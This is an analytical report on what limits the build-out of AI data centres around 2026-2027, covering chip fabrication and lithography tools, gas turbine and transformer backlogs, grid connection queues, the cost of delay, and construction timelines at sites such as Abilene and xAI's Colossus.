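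TSMC limits its expansion partly by choice, to avoid paying for plants it may not fill. In April its finance chief said that revenue should keep growing faster than capital spending over the next several years. A customer that guaranteed to buy the output could probably persuade TSMC to start more plants.

More money would have little effect on supply in 2027, however. Wei said in April that TSMC was asking its suppliers to deliver tools early. Paying more might help TSMC get them, but another chipmaker would then have to wait longer. TSMC was also converting tools from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre process that many AI chips use, which leaves less capacity for other products.

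A large plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month and prints 20 EUV layers on each would need a million exposures a month. A lithography machine that handles 230 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time manages about 117,000, so the plant would need roughly eight or nine machines. ASML's planned increase of 20 machines in 2027 is therefore enough for only about two more plants of this size than it could have equipped at its 2026 rate.

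Price is not the main obstacle. ASML's EUV machines sold for about €240 million each in the third quarter of 2026. Four plants would need 34 of them, which would cost about €8 billion, less than a tenth of the $100 billion that TSMC has committed to its next Arizona plants and packaging facilities. Paying twice the usual price for the machines would raise the cost of the whole project by less than 10%.

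Lithography machines also need not delay a plant started now. TSMC allowed 29 months between the start of construction and the arrival of the first tools at its third Arizona plant. On the same schedule, a plant started in December 2026 would need its first tools in about May 2029. ASML and Zeiss could expand production by then if customers soon committed to buying the machines. Extra money in late 2026 could therefore add a good deal of chipmaking capacity around the end of the decade.

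A buyer can also try to build its own plant. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning one called Terafab. By October 2026 they were discussing it with TSMC, which insisted on running any plant that resulted. Musk's companies could pay for the building and tools, but TSMC would have to find experienced staff while working on nearly 25 other projects.

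## How long power supply takes

A company that orders a large gas turbine at the end of 2026 will probably receive it in 2031. A chip plant started on the same day could be at full output by then, on TSMC's timetable. Most of the wait for the turbine is time spent in a queue, as is much of the wait for the other things a data centre needs to get electricity.

### The parts and their lead times

A data centre that buys from the public grid needs a grid connection, and sometimes a new transmission line. One that burns gas on site needs turbines, a pipeline and an air pollution permit. Both need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong. These are rough American figures:

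| Part | Lead time | Queue time | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | About 3 years | About 2 years |
| Large transformer | About 2½ years | About 1½ years | About 1 year |
| Grid connection | 2½–5 years | Often more than half | The rest |
| Long transmission line | 10 years or more | Most of it | 2–3 years |
| Long gas pipeline | 3 years or more | 1–3 years | 1–2 years |
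| Air permit for a gas plant | 12–18 months | All of it | None |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for a gas turbine at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). A turbine probably takes no longer to make than it did in 2021, so buyers spend about three of the five years waiting in the queue.

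Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large transformer took about 128 weeks to arrive, up from roughly a year before the shortage. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes backlogs of several years for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. Electronics could eventually replace some of this equipment. According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a large cloud company has ordered a solid-state transformer from GE Vernova. The unit handles only 6 MW, so a gigawatt site would need more than 160.

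Most of the delay in building transmission lines comes before construction. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on planning and permits, then scheduled less than three years for construction. Pipelines can also be delayed after construction begins. The owners of the Mountain Valley Pipeline in the eastern United States applied for federal approval in 2015 and began building in 2018, but lawsuits repeatedly stopped the work, and gas did not flow until 2024.

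An owner can work on most of these parts at the same time, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the lead times. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a simple gas plant takes 40 months to build and that 30% of the work, or 12 months, has to wait for the turbine. If the turbine takes five years to arrive, the plant takes six. The permit, the transformer and a three-year pipeline could each take somewhat longer without delaying the plant, so paying to speed them up would save no time.

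### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova publishes a figure for its firm orders plus *slot reservations*, for which customers pay to hold a place on the production schedule before they place a full order. It almost doubled in the year to September 2026:

| Date | Turbines under contract |
|---|---|
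| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | 122 GW |
| December 2026 (expected) | Over 130 GW |
| December 2027 (expected) | At least 150 GW |

The 2025 figures are from GE Vernova (2025) and a later company release. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) expected to end the year with at least 125 GW. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. It was making about 20 GW of turbines a year, so the 116 GW backlog was nearly six years of output. The September figure is from the results of 28 October, as reported in Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). The expected totals for the end of 2026 and 2027 are from Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes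 dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026).

The company may actually deliver a little less than 20 GW a year. ServerNews reports that it signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, while its total under contract rose by only 39 GW. It presumably delivered the 13 GW difference, a rate of about 17 GW a year.

GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030. If its output rises in equal steps from 20 GW in 2027 to 30 GW in 2030 and then stays there, the 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026 would keep its factories busy for five years, until the end of 2031. The 150 GW it expects to have under contract a year later would keep them busy for a little over five years, until spring 2033. The company would raise its output by half without shortening the queue, because customers keep signing new contracts. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that turbine lead times would start to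 fall by 2027, but GE Vernova's figures don't yet show this.

Some of the queue may disappear, however, because only about 90 GW of the 150 GW would be firm orders. A lot can also depend on a single customer. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is buying equipment for just under 8 GW of demand at a planned power plant and data centre in Ohio, equivalent to about 40% of GE Vernova's yearly turbine output. Reuters reports that SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November after revising its procurement plans for several data centre projects, including this one. By then GE Vernova had collected more than half of the contract's cash value, though deliveries pick up only in 2028 and 2029. Like the deposits in the turbine maker example, such a large payment protects the supplier if the customer changes its mind.

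### Blades, castings and the other makers

A turbine maker can add assembly halls fairly quickly, but it is harder to expand the supply of blades and vanes for the hottest section, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal. A foundry makes a wax model of each blade, surrounds it with ceramic, melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy. For the most demanding blades, it then draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal forms long crystals or a single crystal. Workers dissolve the ceramic cores inside the blade to open cooling channels, then machine, coat and inspect it.

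A foundry can make more blades by adding furnaces, but each blade still has to cool slowly and go through the later steps in order. Only a few foundries can do this work, and they also supply jet engine makers. Participants in a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in spring 2026 identified shortages of workers skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair, according to The Vanguard USA. They also raised concerns about supplies of rhenium, hafnium, cobalt and yttrium. Many turbines from around 2000 now need major overhauls, which use the same foundries and repair shops as new machines.

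Siemens Energy is in a similar position to GE Vernova. According to S&P Global, it had about 60 GW of turbine orders by the end of March 2026 and had filled its schedule until fiscal 2028. It expected orders and reservations to reach 90–100 GW by the end of September. *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026), a Turkish summary of the November results, reports that gas orders rose 46% in the year, to €32.8 billion. The total order book, which includes grid equipment and servicing, reached €164 billion. That was almost four times annual revenue, according to dpa's *Energietechnik* (2026).

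Siemens Energy's revenue grew 15.5% in the year, and its workforce grew about 5%. The company expects revenue to grow another 14–16% in fiscal 2027, according to cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* (2026). Part of the growth comes from higher prices, so output is growing more slowly than revenue.

Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large gas turbines on order in August (Penrod, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026). It plans to double its capacity to build them between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, which is growth of about 12% a year. The investment is over ¥100 billion (about $635 million), according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia interview.

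That is a small sum for this industry. GE Vernova paid its shareholders $5.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Zonebourse. It has also agreed to buy Trench, a maker of high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). The deal gives GE Vernova 11 existing factories, but it won't increase the world's supply of equipment unless GE Vernova expands them. The turbine makers can afford to grow faster, but they are short of foundries and skilled workers, and they are wary after the collapse that followed the last turbine boom.

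Prices have risen less than lead times. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% above 2025, while Mitsubishi puts its increase at about 20%. Lead times grew by about 150% between 2021 and 2025. Carlton found that prices also rose less than lead times for American machinery in the 1960s.

High prices are also attracting other suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Ansaldo could supply buyers who can't get a production slot from the three largest makers, but it needs castings and skilled workers too.

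### Waiting for the grid

The best American data on connection times are Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's records of power plants waiting to join the grid. Plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked for a connection about five years earlier, compared with less than two years for plants that opened in 2008. Much of that time passes before the developer and the grid operator sign an agreement. The operator has to study how each project would affect the network, and may have to repeat the studies for projects later in the queue when one withdraws. Withdrawals are common, and only about 14% of the capacity that joined the queues between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

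These records cover plants that supply power. Data centres, which draw it, go through a different process, often with a local utility, and no national database tracks how long that takes. The causes of delay are similar, though. Developers file requests in several places but build in only one, so the operator has to plan for far more demand than will ever appear. A fee or deposit that developers lose if they withdraw would discourage this and could shorten the queue without new equipment.

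A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can also cut off new large users in an emergency. Texas still paused its process for large users in August 2026, causing further delay. A developer who was ready to build could not avoid a pause like this by offering to pay more.

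Federal policy has moved towards faster connections for users who put less strain on the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to set rules for users above 20 MW. He proposed quicker studies for those who bring their own generators or agree to cut demand when asked. In December the commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, to set terms for data centres built beside power plants.

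Faster studies by grid operators help only where the grid has spare capacity. In some American regions the grid and its power plants are near their limits, and there have been halts on new data centres, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026). A data centre there may have to wait for a new power line or power plant.

### What a month of delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues estimated how much it is worth to get power sooner. They value an hour of computing on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at its market rent of $2.40. A company could rent the chip out at that price, so they treat the rent as a minimum value. Their main example is a site with 100,000 chips and a peak load of 131 MW. One idle month there costs

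$$100{,}000 \times 730\text{ hours} \times \$2.40 \approx \$175\text{ million}.$$

They add the value of all the computing lost before a site opens to the cost of building and running its power supply. They discount both at 7% a year and divide by the discounted amount of electricity the site will use:

$$\text{speed-adjusted cost} = \frac{\text{construction} + \text{operation} + \text{lost computing}}{\text{electricity delivered}}.$$

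Newkirk and colleagues calculated the cost per kilowatt-hour, including the cost of waiting for power, at 4,317 places across the continental United States. They compared a gas plant on site, a grid connection and two kinds of solar plant with batteries. One solar design converts its power to alternating current, as on the public grid, and the other uses direct current throughout. Direct current suits a data centre because panels and batteries supply it and chips run on it. The direct-current design was 18% cheaper on average.

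Solar power with batteries is expensive if the value of getting power sooner is ignored. At the West Texas site, the direct-current system delivers electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users on the grid in parts of Texas pay less than 6 cents. The owner has to buy enough panels and batteries to get through the longest cloudy spell, so two places with the same annual sunshine can have very different costs. For example, Newkirk and colleagues give 21 cents for a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents for a foggy one in northern California.

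But solar is the fastest of the four options in their model. They assume 24 months for solar with batteries, 48 months for gas (36 for the turbine to arrive and 12 to finish the plant) and 30 to 60 months for the grid, depending on the region. Waiting an extra two years for gas would cost the 100,000-chip site $4.2 billion in lost computing before discounting. The figures for West Texas imply that the solar and battery system costs about $2.5 billion over its lifetime, including replacement batteries.

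When the cost of lost computing is included, direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid is cheapest in the other 15%. The grid is cheapest where electricity prices are low and connections are quick, as in eastern Texas and Georgia. If gas plants took only three years, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The gas assumption looks optimistic. With a five-year wait for the turbine, the plant would take 72 months instead of 48. The solar assumption may be optimistic too, because the model assumes that land can be acquired without trouble and that equipment nobody yet makes at scale will be available. The grid times come from the Berkeley data on power plants, so they may be too long or too short for data centres. The model also leaves out the cost of upgrading the grid for a large new user, which makes the grid look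 cheaper than it is.

The value of a chip-hour is the most important assumption. Newkirk and colleagues calculate the value at which solar and the grid would be equally attractive to a company, and the median across locations is $1.61. A company that already owns idle chips may lose the full $2.40, but one that orders its chips to arrive with the power avoids paying for them while it waits. If the chips, servers and staff cost $1 per chip-hour, it loses $1.40, which is below $1.61, so the grid would beat solar in more than half of the locations. A company racing to train a better model than its rivals might value the same hour at far more than the rent, which would favour solar again.

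The percentages are also shares of locations, and data centres are spread unevenly across those locations because they need fibre-optic cables and workers, and some have to be near their users. The result is most useful to a company that can choose its site freely, as it often can for training AI models.

### Other ways round the queue

Newkirk and colleagues left out several options that data centre companies already use. Some of the prices below are rough industry figures from 2025 and 2026, and they cover different things, so they are only a guide:

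| Option | Time to get power | Cost per kW | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 18–36 months, sometimes up to 5 years | $2,000–3,000 | Growing queues, air permits |
| Gas engines | 15–24 months | $1,500–2,500 | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | A few months to a year | $3,000–4,000 | Small factory output |
| Solar with batteries | 24 months | About $19,000 over its lifetime | Land and cloudy weather |
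| Flexible demand | As long as the grid study takes | Lost computing time | Grid operator must agree |
| Restarted nuclear plant | About 3–4 years | About $1,900 | Very few suitable plants |

The solar figure looks extreme partly because it includes a lifetime of energy, whereas a gas plant must also buy fuel. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a typical small turbine running all year would burn about $315 of gas a year per kilowatt of capacity, or around $3,700 over 25 years after discounting at 7%. Solar still costs much more, and most of its cost is due at the start.

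Small turbines and engines can arrive sooner than large turbines because factories make them in larger numbers. A site can start with the first few units and add more later, as xAI did with temporary turbines in Memphis. But smaller units usually burn more gas for the same electricity than a large plant that captures waste heat, and a site without a grid connection needs spare units in case one fails. Demand has already lengthened some of the waits for smaller machines. The usual wait for smaller turbines is 18–36 months, according to The Vanguard USA, but the Japanese manufacturer Kawasaki told Nikkei Asia that its small and medium turbines had a backlog of about five years.

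Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they are quiet and produce little local air pollution. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier to data centres, has promised some customers delivery in about three months. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. Two 1 GW sites could take a full year's output, and the next customer would then have to wait for fuel cells too.

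Restarting a closed nuclear plant avoids most of the construction. In 2024 the power company Constellation agreed to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the output to Microsoft. It expected the restart to cost $1.6 billion and provide 835 MW starting in 2028, a date it later moved up to 2027. But the three closed American reactors with restart plans have a combined capacity of only about 2.3 GW.

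Flexible demand may be the cheapest option. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours may be able to connect before anyone builds a new power plant or line. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users reduced their annual consumption by 0.25%. The estimate covers whole regions, so a particular site may still need a stronger local line.

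Newkirk and colleagues' figures imply that a 0.25% cut would cost the 100,000-chip site about $5 million a year. If agreeing to the cut brought the connection forward by a month, the owner would gain $175 million, enough to pay for more than 30 years of interruptions. Batteries or backup generators could keep the most important work running. Newkirk and colleagues also found that the value of computing alone never justified the cost of raising a solar site's availability from 99% to 99.9%, which suggests that AI training can tolerate some interruptions. Interruptions may be more of a problem for a service that answers users' questions.

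### Is power the limit?

Some evidence suggests that power already limits the build-out. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had too few powered buildings to put them in. Siemens Energy says supply limits the turbine market.

The opposing argument is that power is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies can pay whatever power costs. Patel and Dean's figure of 7% for generation supports this, and so do rental prices for chips. In an hour, one H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about a kilowatt-hour of electricity and earns $2.40 in rent. Paying 27 cents a kilowatt-hour for solar power instead of 6 cents for grid power takes up another 9% of that income, so a company could pay far more than ordinary electricity customers and still make money.

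This argument is convincing for a single company, which can buy fuel cells, move to a sunnier state or outbid a utility for a turbine. About 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data centre operators, according to ServerNews, so there are many other buyers to outbid. But if a utility loses its place in the queue, its customers may face higher bills or less reliable power.

The industry as a whole will find it harder. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or about 17 GW a year. That is roughly GE Vernova's entire annual turbine output, which goes to customers around the world. If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output, meeting this demand with solar power would take over 50 GW of panels a year. That figure doesn't allow for losses or cloudy weather. The United States installed about that much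 in 2024, so the industry would need to double the number of crews and find the land.

Companies can combine several power sources, which together could supply a good deal. Most of the extra power before 2029 would have to come from spare grid capacity, batteries, solar panels and smaller generators, because large turbines ordered now will arrive too late. Spare grid capacity is potentially the largest of these sources and costs the least, but using it depends on utilities and regulators accepting flexible users, and on developers trusting that interruptions will stay as rare as promised.

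Eisaku Ito, the head of Mitsubishi Heavy, expects the high cost of off-grid power to push data centres back to utilities (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). His company sells turbines to utilities, so he has an interest in this outcome, but he could be right if chip rents fall. At a rent of $1 an hour, the extra 21 cents for solar power would be about a fifth of the rent, and each month of delay at the 100,000-chip site would cost $73 million instead of $175 million.

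Whether power is the limit also depends on the supply of chips. If a memory shortage delays a site's chips until month 36, its owner gains nothing by paying extra to get power in month 24.

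## How long data centres take

Opening a large data centre takes less time than bringing a new chip plant to full output or getting a large gas turbine ordered today. At the big, well-documented American sites, the first chips were running 16 to 33 months after land clearing began. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, took about four months at one site and eight at another, starting with an existing building both times.

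### The steps, and why a campus opens in phases

Once the developer has land, permits and a promise of electricity, crews level the ground, lay foundations and put up the building's shell. Electricians and pipefitters then install transformers, switchgear, backup generators and cooling. Technicians bring in the racks and join them with fibre-optic cable so that thousands of chips can work on the same task. In the final tests, known as commissioning, engineers run everything together at full load and cut the power to see whether the backup takes over.

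At Abilene, crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on 31 May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that follows large data centres by satellite. Cleanview, which tracks power and data centre projects, says the first shell was finished in December 2024. Racks began to arrive in June 2025, and the building was fully running around 26 September. The shell therefore took six or seven months, the power and cooling equipment about six, and the racks, network and tests about three.

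*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18–24 months for the shell alone in most American markets, though this probably covers more than walls and a roof. It also cites an average wait of four years for power.

A campus doesn't have to open all at once. If it has $n$ buildings, each takes $b$ months, and crews start a new one every $s$ months, the whole campus takes

$$b + (n-1)s.$$

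The Abilene campus has eight buildings, and the first took 16 months. If each took that long and a new one started every two months, the campus would take 30 months, close to the 29 that Epoch estimates it took. Starting all eight together would in principle take only 16 months, but the owner would need eight foundation crews at once, and then eight crews of electricians. With staggered starts, one crew can move from building to building.

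Opening each building as soon as it is ready also recovers some of the lost time. In the 30-month plan, the first building runs for 14 months before the last one opens, the second for 12, and so on. In total, this equals seven months of operation for the whole campus.

Some equipment serves several buildings and has to be ready before any of them can open. Abilene's first two buildings could use a 200 MW substation that had been there since 2022, but the later ones needed a new 1 GW substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. Epoch AI points out in an essay on lead times that a builder may also want to complete one building before starting the others, to avoid repeating mistakes.

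### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. It dates first operation from company statements, official documents or images of a finished building with power and cooling in place. If it can see only a finished roof, it assumes the building opens 150 days later, or later still if the cooling or power equipment is missing. The third milestone is when the site reaches 1 GW of total power, including cooling.

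Most of Epoch's figures are for *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment alone can draw. Epoch works this out from the number of chips when it knows that number, and otherwise from the number and size of the cooling units outside. Cooling and other overheads usually add 20–50% to IT power.

The table uses Epoch's Abilene page and its site pages *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Meta Hyperion* and *Colossus 2*. The last column adds the overhead to Epoch's figures for IT power.

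| Site | Clearing began | First operation | Time taken | IT power at first operation | 1 GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months | 321 MW | Not expected |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months | 369 MW | 2027 or 2028 (projected) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 398 MW | March 2026 |
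| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW | November 2026 (estimated) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028 (projected) | 36 months | 1,632 MW | January 2028 (projected) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW | June 2026 |

Even among the past dates, some are better supported than others. Microsoft announced the opening date of Fairwater Wisconsin, and a company filing supports the date for Colossus 2's first cluster. At New Carlisle, Epoch assumed that seven buildings were running in June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for over five months. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running there.

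The 150-day assumption can be optimistic. At Abilene it would have given an estimate of May 2025 for the first opening, five months after the shell was finished. Waiting until the chillers were visible would have moved the estimate to June, which was still three months too early.

Detailed satellite images are also scarce. Free ones arrive about every three days when the sky is clear, but they are too coarse to show much equipment, and Epoch's page on Hyperion relies on just two high-resolution images. The database can lag behind the news too. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said on 10 September that six buildings were ready. Epoch raised its estimate for the site from 421 MW to 618 MW on 28 October, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

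Power estimates based on cooling equipment could be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how hard the fans run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says errors have been smaller in practice, with about 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4. An error of that size can still shift the estimated date when a campus reaches a given capacity by months. Suppose Epoch estimates that a campus growing by 100 MW a month has just reached 1 GW. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the campus has about 714 MW and needs about three more months. If it is too low by the same factor, the campus passed 1 GW four months ago.

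Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first thought the cooling units at Fairwater Wisconsin were evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now estimates 369 MW.

Land clearing also comes after the developer has chosen a site and designed at least part of the project, so these times are shorter than the full lead time. Companies sometimes count from an even later date. Microsoft (2026) described Fairwater Wisconsin as finished ahead of schedule about two years after its announcement in May 2024, but crews had begun clearing the land ten months before the announcement.

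### Colossus in 122 days

On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in Memphis that weekend, in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). The other main sources are suppliers. Charles Liang, the head of the server maker Supermicro, gave the same number, and Supermicro sponsored the site tour that Kennedy describes in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*.

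The cluster powered up in September, so a 122-day build would have started in early May. Fortune wrote that xAI chose the site only in June, but Cleanview reports that the first mobile generators arrived four months before the cluster powered up. Work on site could therefore plausibly have begun in May, though planning would have begun earlier.

Contractors had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, so xAI took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. The building already had a roof, a large open floor and a 15 MW power supply.

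Some of the remaining work could happen elsewhere while crews prepared the building. Liang told a conference covered by Fortune (2025) that Supermicro assembles its racks in San Jose and ships them ready to plug in. Dell also supplied equipment, so xAI did not depend on a single server maker.

The factory had 15 MW of power, about a ninth of the 131 MW that 100,000 chips need according to Newkirk and colleagues. xAI brought in mobile generators and then gas turbines rather than wait for the grid. By May 2025, eight months after the start, the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150 MW.

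It is hard to say how much extra xAI paid for speed, but a large premium would have been worth paying. At the rent Newkirk and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips would bring in about $175 million a month. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, opening 14 to 20 months sooner than the contractors had quoted was worth $2.5–3.5 billion. Epoch puts ordinary construction at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or at most about $1.6 billion for a site this size, so xAI could have paid double that and still come out ahead.

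The project had drawbacks for people living near the site. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, reported 35 gas turbines there, while xAI's permit covered 15, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. Opponents accused xAI of breaking the Clean Air Act, and lawsuits followed. By then the chips had been running for months, so any penalty would come after xAI had already benefited from starting sooner.

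xAI doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. The growth did not continue for long, however. Epoch AI saw no major changes at the site between February and June 2026, when it had about 340 MW of IT power. To keep expanding at this speed, xAI needed another empty building.

### Colossus 2, Abilene and Hyperion

xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, along with 100 acres of neighbouring land. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment there for about 200 MW and wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. CRE Daily reported this as 200 MW of power "already up and running". But Epoch's images from 8 September show gas turbines that were not yet fully connected, and Epoch dates the first working cluster to 19 October.

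Forecasts of the next stage were too optimistic as well. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* suggested that a gigawatt might follow three months after the first 200 MW. Epoch had projected a gigawatt within 12 months of the start, according to Quartz (2026). Based on Epoch's later figures, the site probably passed 1 GW of total power between April and June 2026, 14 to 16 months after clearing began. That is much shorter than the 25 months at New Carlisle or the 29 estimated for Abilene.

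Hyperion looks slower than these two partly because of how Epoch counts. Epoch's January 2028 date for Hyperion is for the whole first phase, with 1,632 MW of IT power, while Abilene took an estimated 29 months to reach 824 MW. Dividing capacity by time gives about 45 MW a month for Hyperion if Meta keeps to its schedule, 28 MW for Abilene, and 61 MW for Colossus 2 up to June 2026. Meta may also open some of Hyperion's buildings before 2028. Two had roofs and much of their cooling equipment by April 2026, and Epoch expected the grid equipment for 1.8 GW to be in service in December.

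Meta is preparing to expand Hyperion. Fortune (2026) reported that crews were working on newly bought land to the west before the first phase was finished. Meta now plans 5 GW at the campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, though Epoch had found no firm evidence by September that all 5 GW would be at one site.

Abilene's first building and the first Colossus need similar amounts of power, so comparing them shows roughly how xAI saved time. Abilene's building took 16 months and Colossus took four. Six or seven months of the difference went on building Abilene's shell, which xAI did not have to do. xAI saved the other five or six months by installing the equipment, racks and network in four months, compared with nine or ten at Abilene, partly because it used temporary generators.

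If xAI's own account is right, companies can therefore speed up fitting-out considerably. But neither Colossus site shows that spending more gets a new shell built faster, because xAI opened both in existing buildings. The best evidence that builders can shorten the shell stage is Meta's use of weatherproof tents for part of its Prometheus site in Ohio, which Epoch notes in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

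Abilene had a head start too, because of its old substation. Crusoe also got a permit for a 360 MW gas plant there only six days after applying, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, although such permits often take a year or more. Having land early is not enough to build quickly. Fairwater Wisconsin is on land once intended for a Foxconn factory (Oladimeji, 2026), and its first building still took 33 months.

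### Electricians and other workers

Large sites need thousands of workers. Abilene had about 6,400 in September 2025, according to *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025), 28% more than the 5,000 on which Patel and Dean based their estimate. Microsoft says nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to its Wisconsin building over two years, but that is a cumulative total, so it can't be compared with the number on site at one time.

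If American data centres add 17 GW a year, as Goldman Sachs expects, and each site takes two years to build, about 34 GW will be under construction at any time. With as many workers per gigawatt as at Abilene, this would take about 180,000 people. If a third of them were electricians, that would be 60,000, or around 8% of the roughly 800,000 in the United States.

The country could probably find that many electricians, but the sites are often far from where they live. Hyperion is expected to support 7,500 construction jobs in a rural parish of about 20,000 people. Most of the crew has to come from elsewhere, so the builder has to pay for travel and lodging as well as higher wages. A very large site can also leave other local employers without electricians.

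An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, so until about 2031 higher pay will mostly draw electricians away from work on houses, offices and chip plants. Prefabrication could ease the shortage sooner, because a factory can train people to do one job and keep them in the same place.

### Local opposition

Towns can stop a data centre project even when it has money and workers. Epoch AI reviewed the seven American Stargate sites and found local opposition in Michigan and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. The Lordstown project uses an old plant with a working substation, and a similar head start helped xAI. The ban may not stop the present project, but it makes adding buildings there or bringing in other companies harder.

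A developer can offer local people jobs, tax revenue or a quieter cooling system, though none of these guarantees a vote in its favour. It can also build elsewhere. The companies behind Stargate chose their next sites in 2025 from 300 proposals in more than 30 states. Losing one site may delay that project by a year or more without slowing the rest of a company's programme much, provided it has other sites ready.

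At Colossus 2, xAI put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch. It has been slower to build an $80 million wastewater plant for its Memphis data centres, whose chips can run without it. Work on the plant stalled for nearly a year and should resume by early 2027, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

### Sites have grown, but build times show no clear trend

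Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but both of Microsoft's Fairwater sites took longer. GlobeSt (2026) reported in January that the times in Epoch's data ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Bigger sites have not consistently taken longer to open. A 42 MW building in Norway took about 18 months, according to Globaïa's copy of Epoch's data, while New Carlisle opened almost ten times as much IT power in 16 months. Microsoft's SAT14 in San Antonio took at least 28 months to open its first 19 MW, apparently because the substation was late. Larger campuses often have more copies of the same building, so size affects the time to finish the whole campus more than the time to open the first building. This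 may not hold for much larger sites, and Epoch expects lead times to lengthen as sites grow.

Any average of finished data centres makes recent ones look too fast, because slower sites begun at the same time are still under construction. For example, a site begun in February 2025 could be recorded as open by November 2026 only if it took 21 months or less. The table therefore doesn't establish that newer sites are faster, although the sites begun in 2023 took 30 months or more and Colossus 2 took eight.

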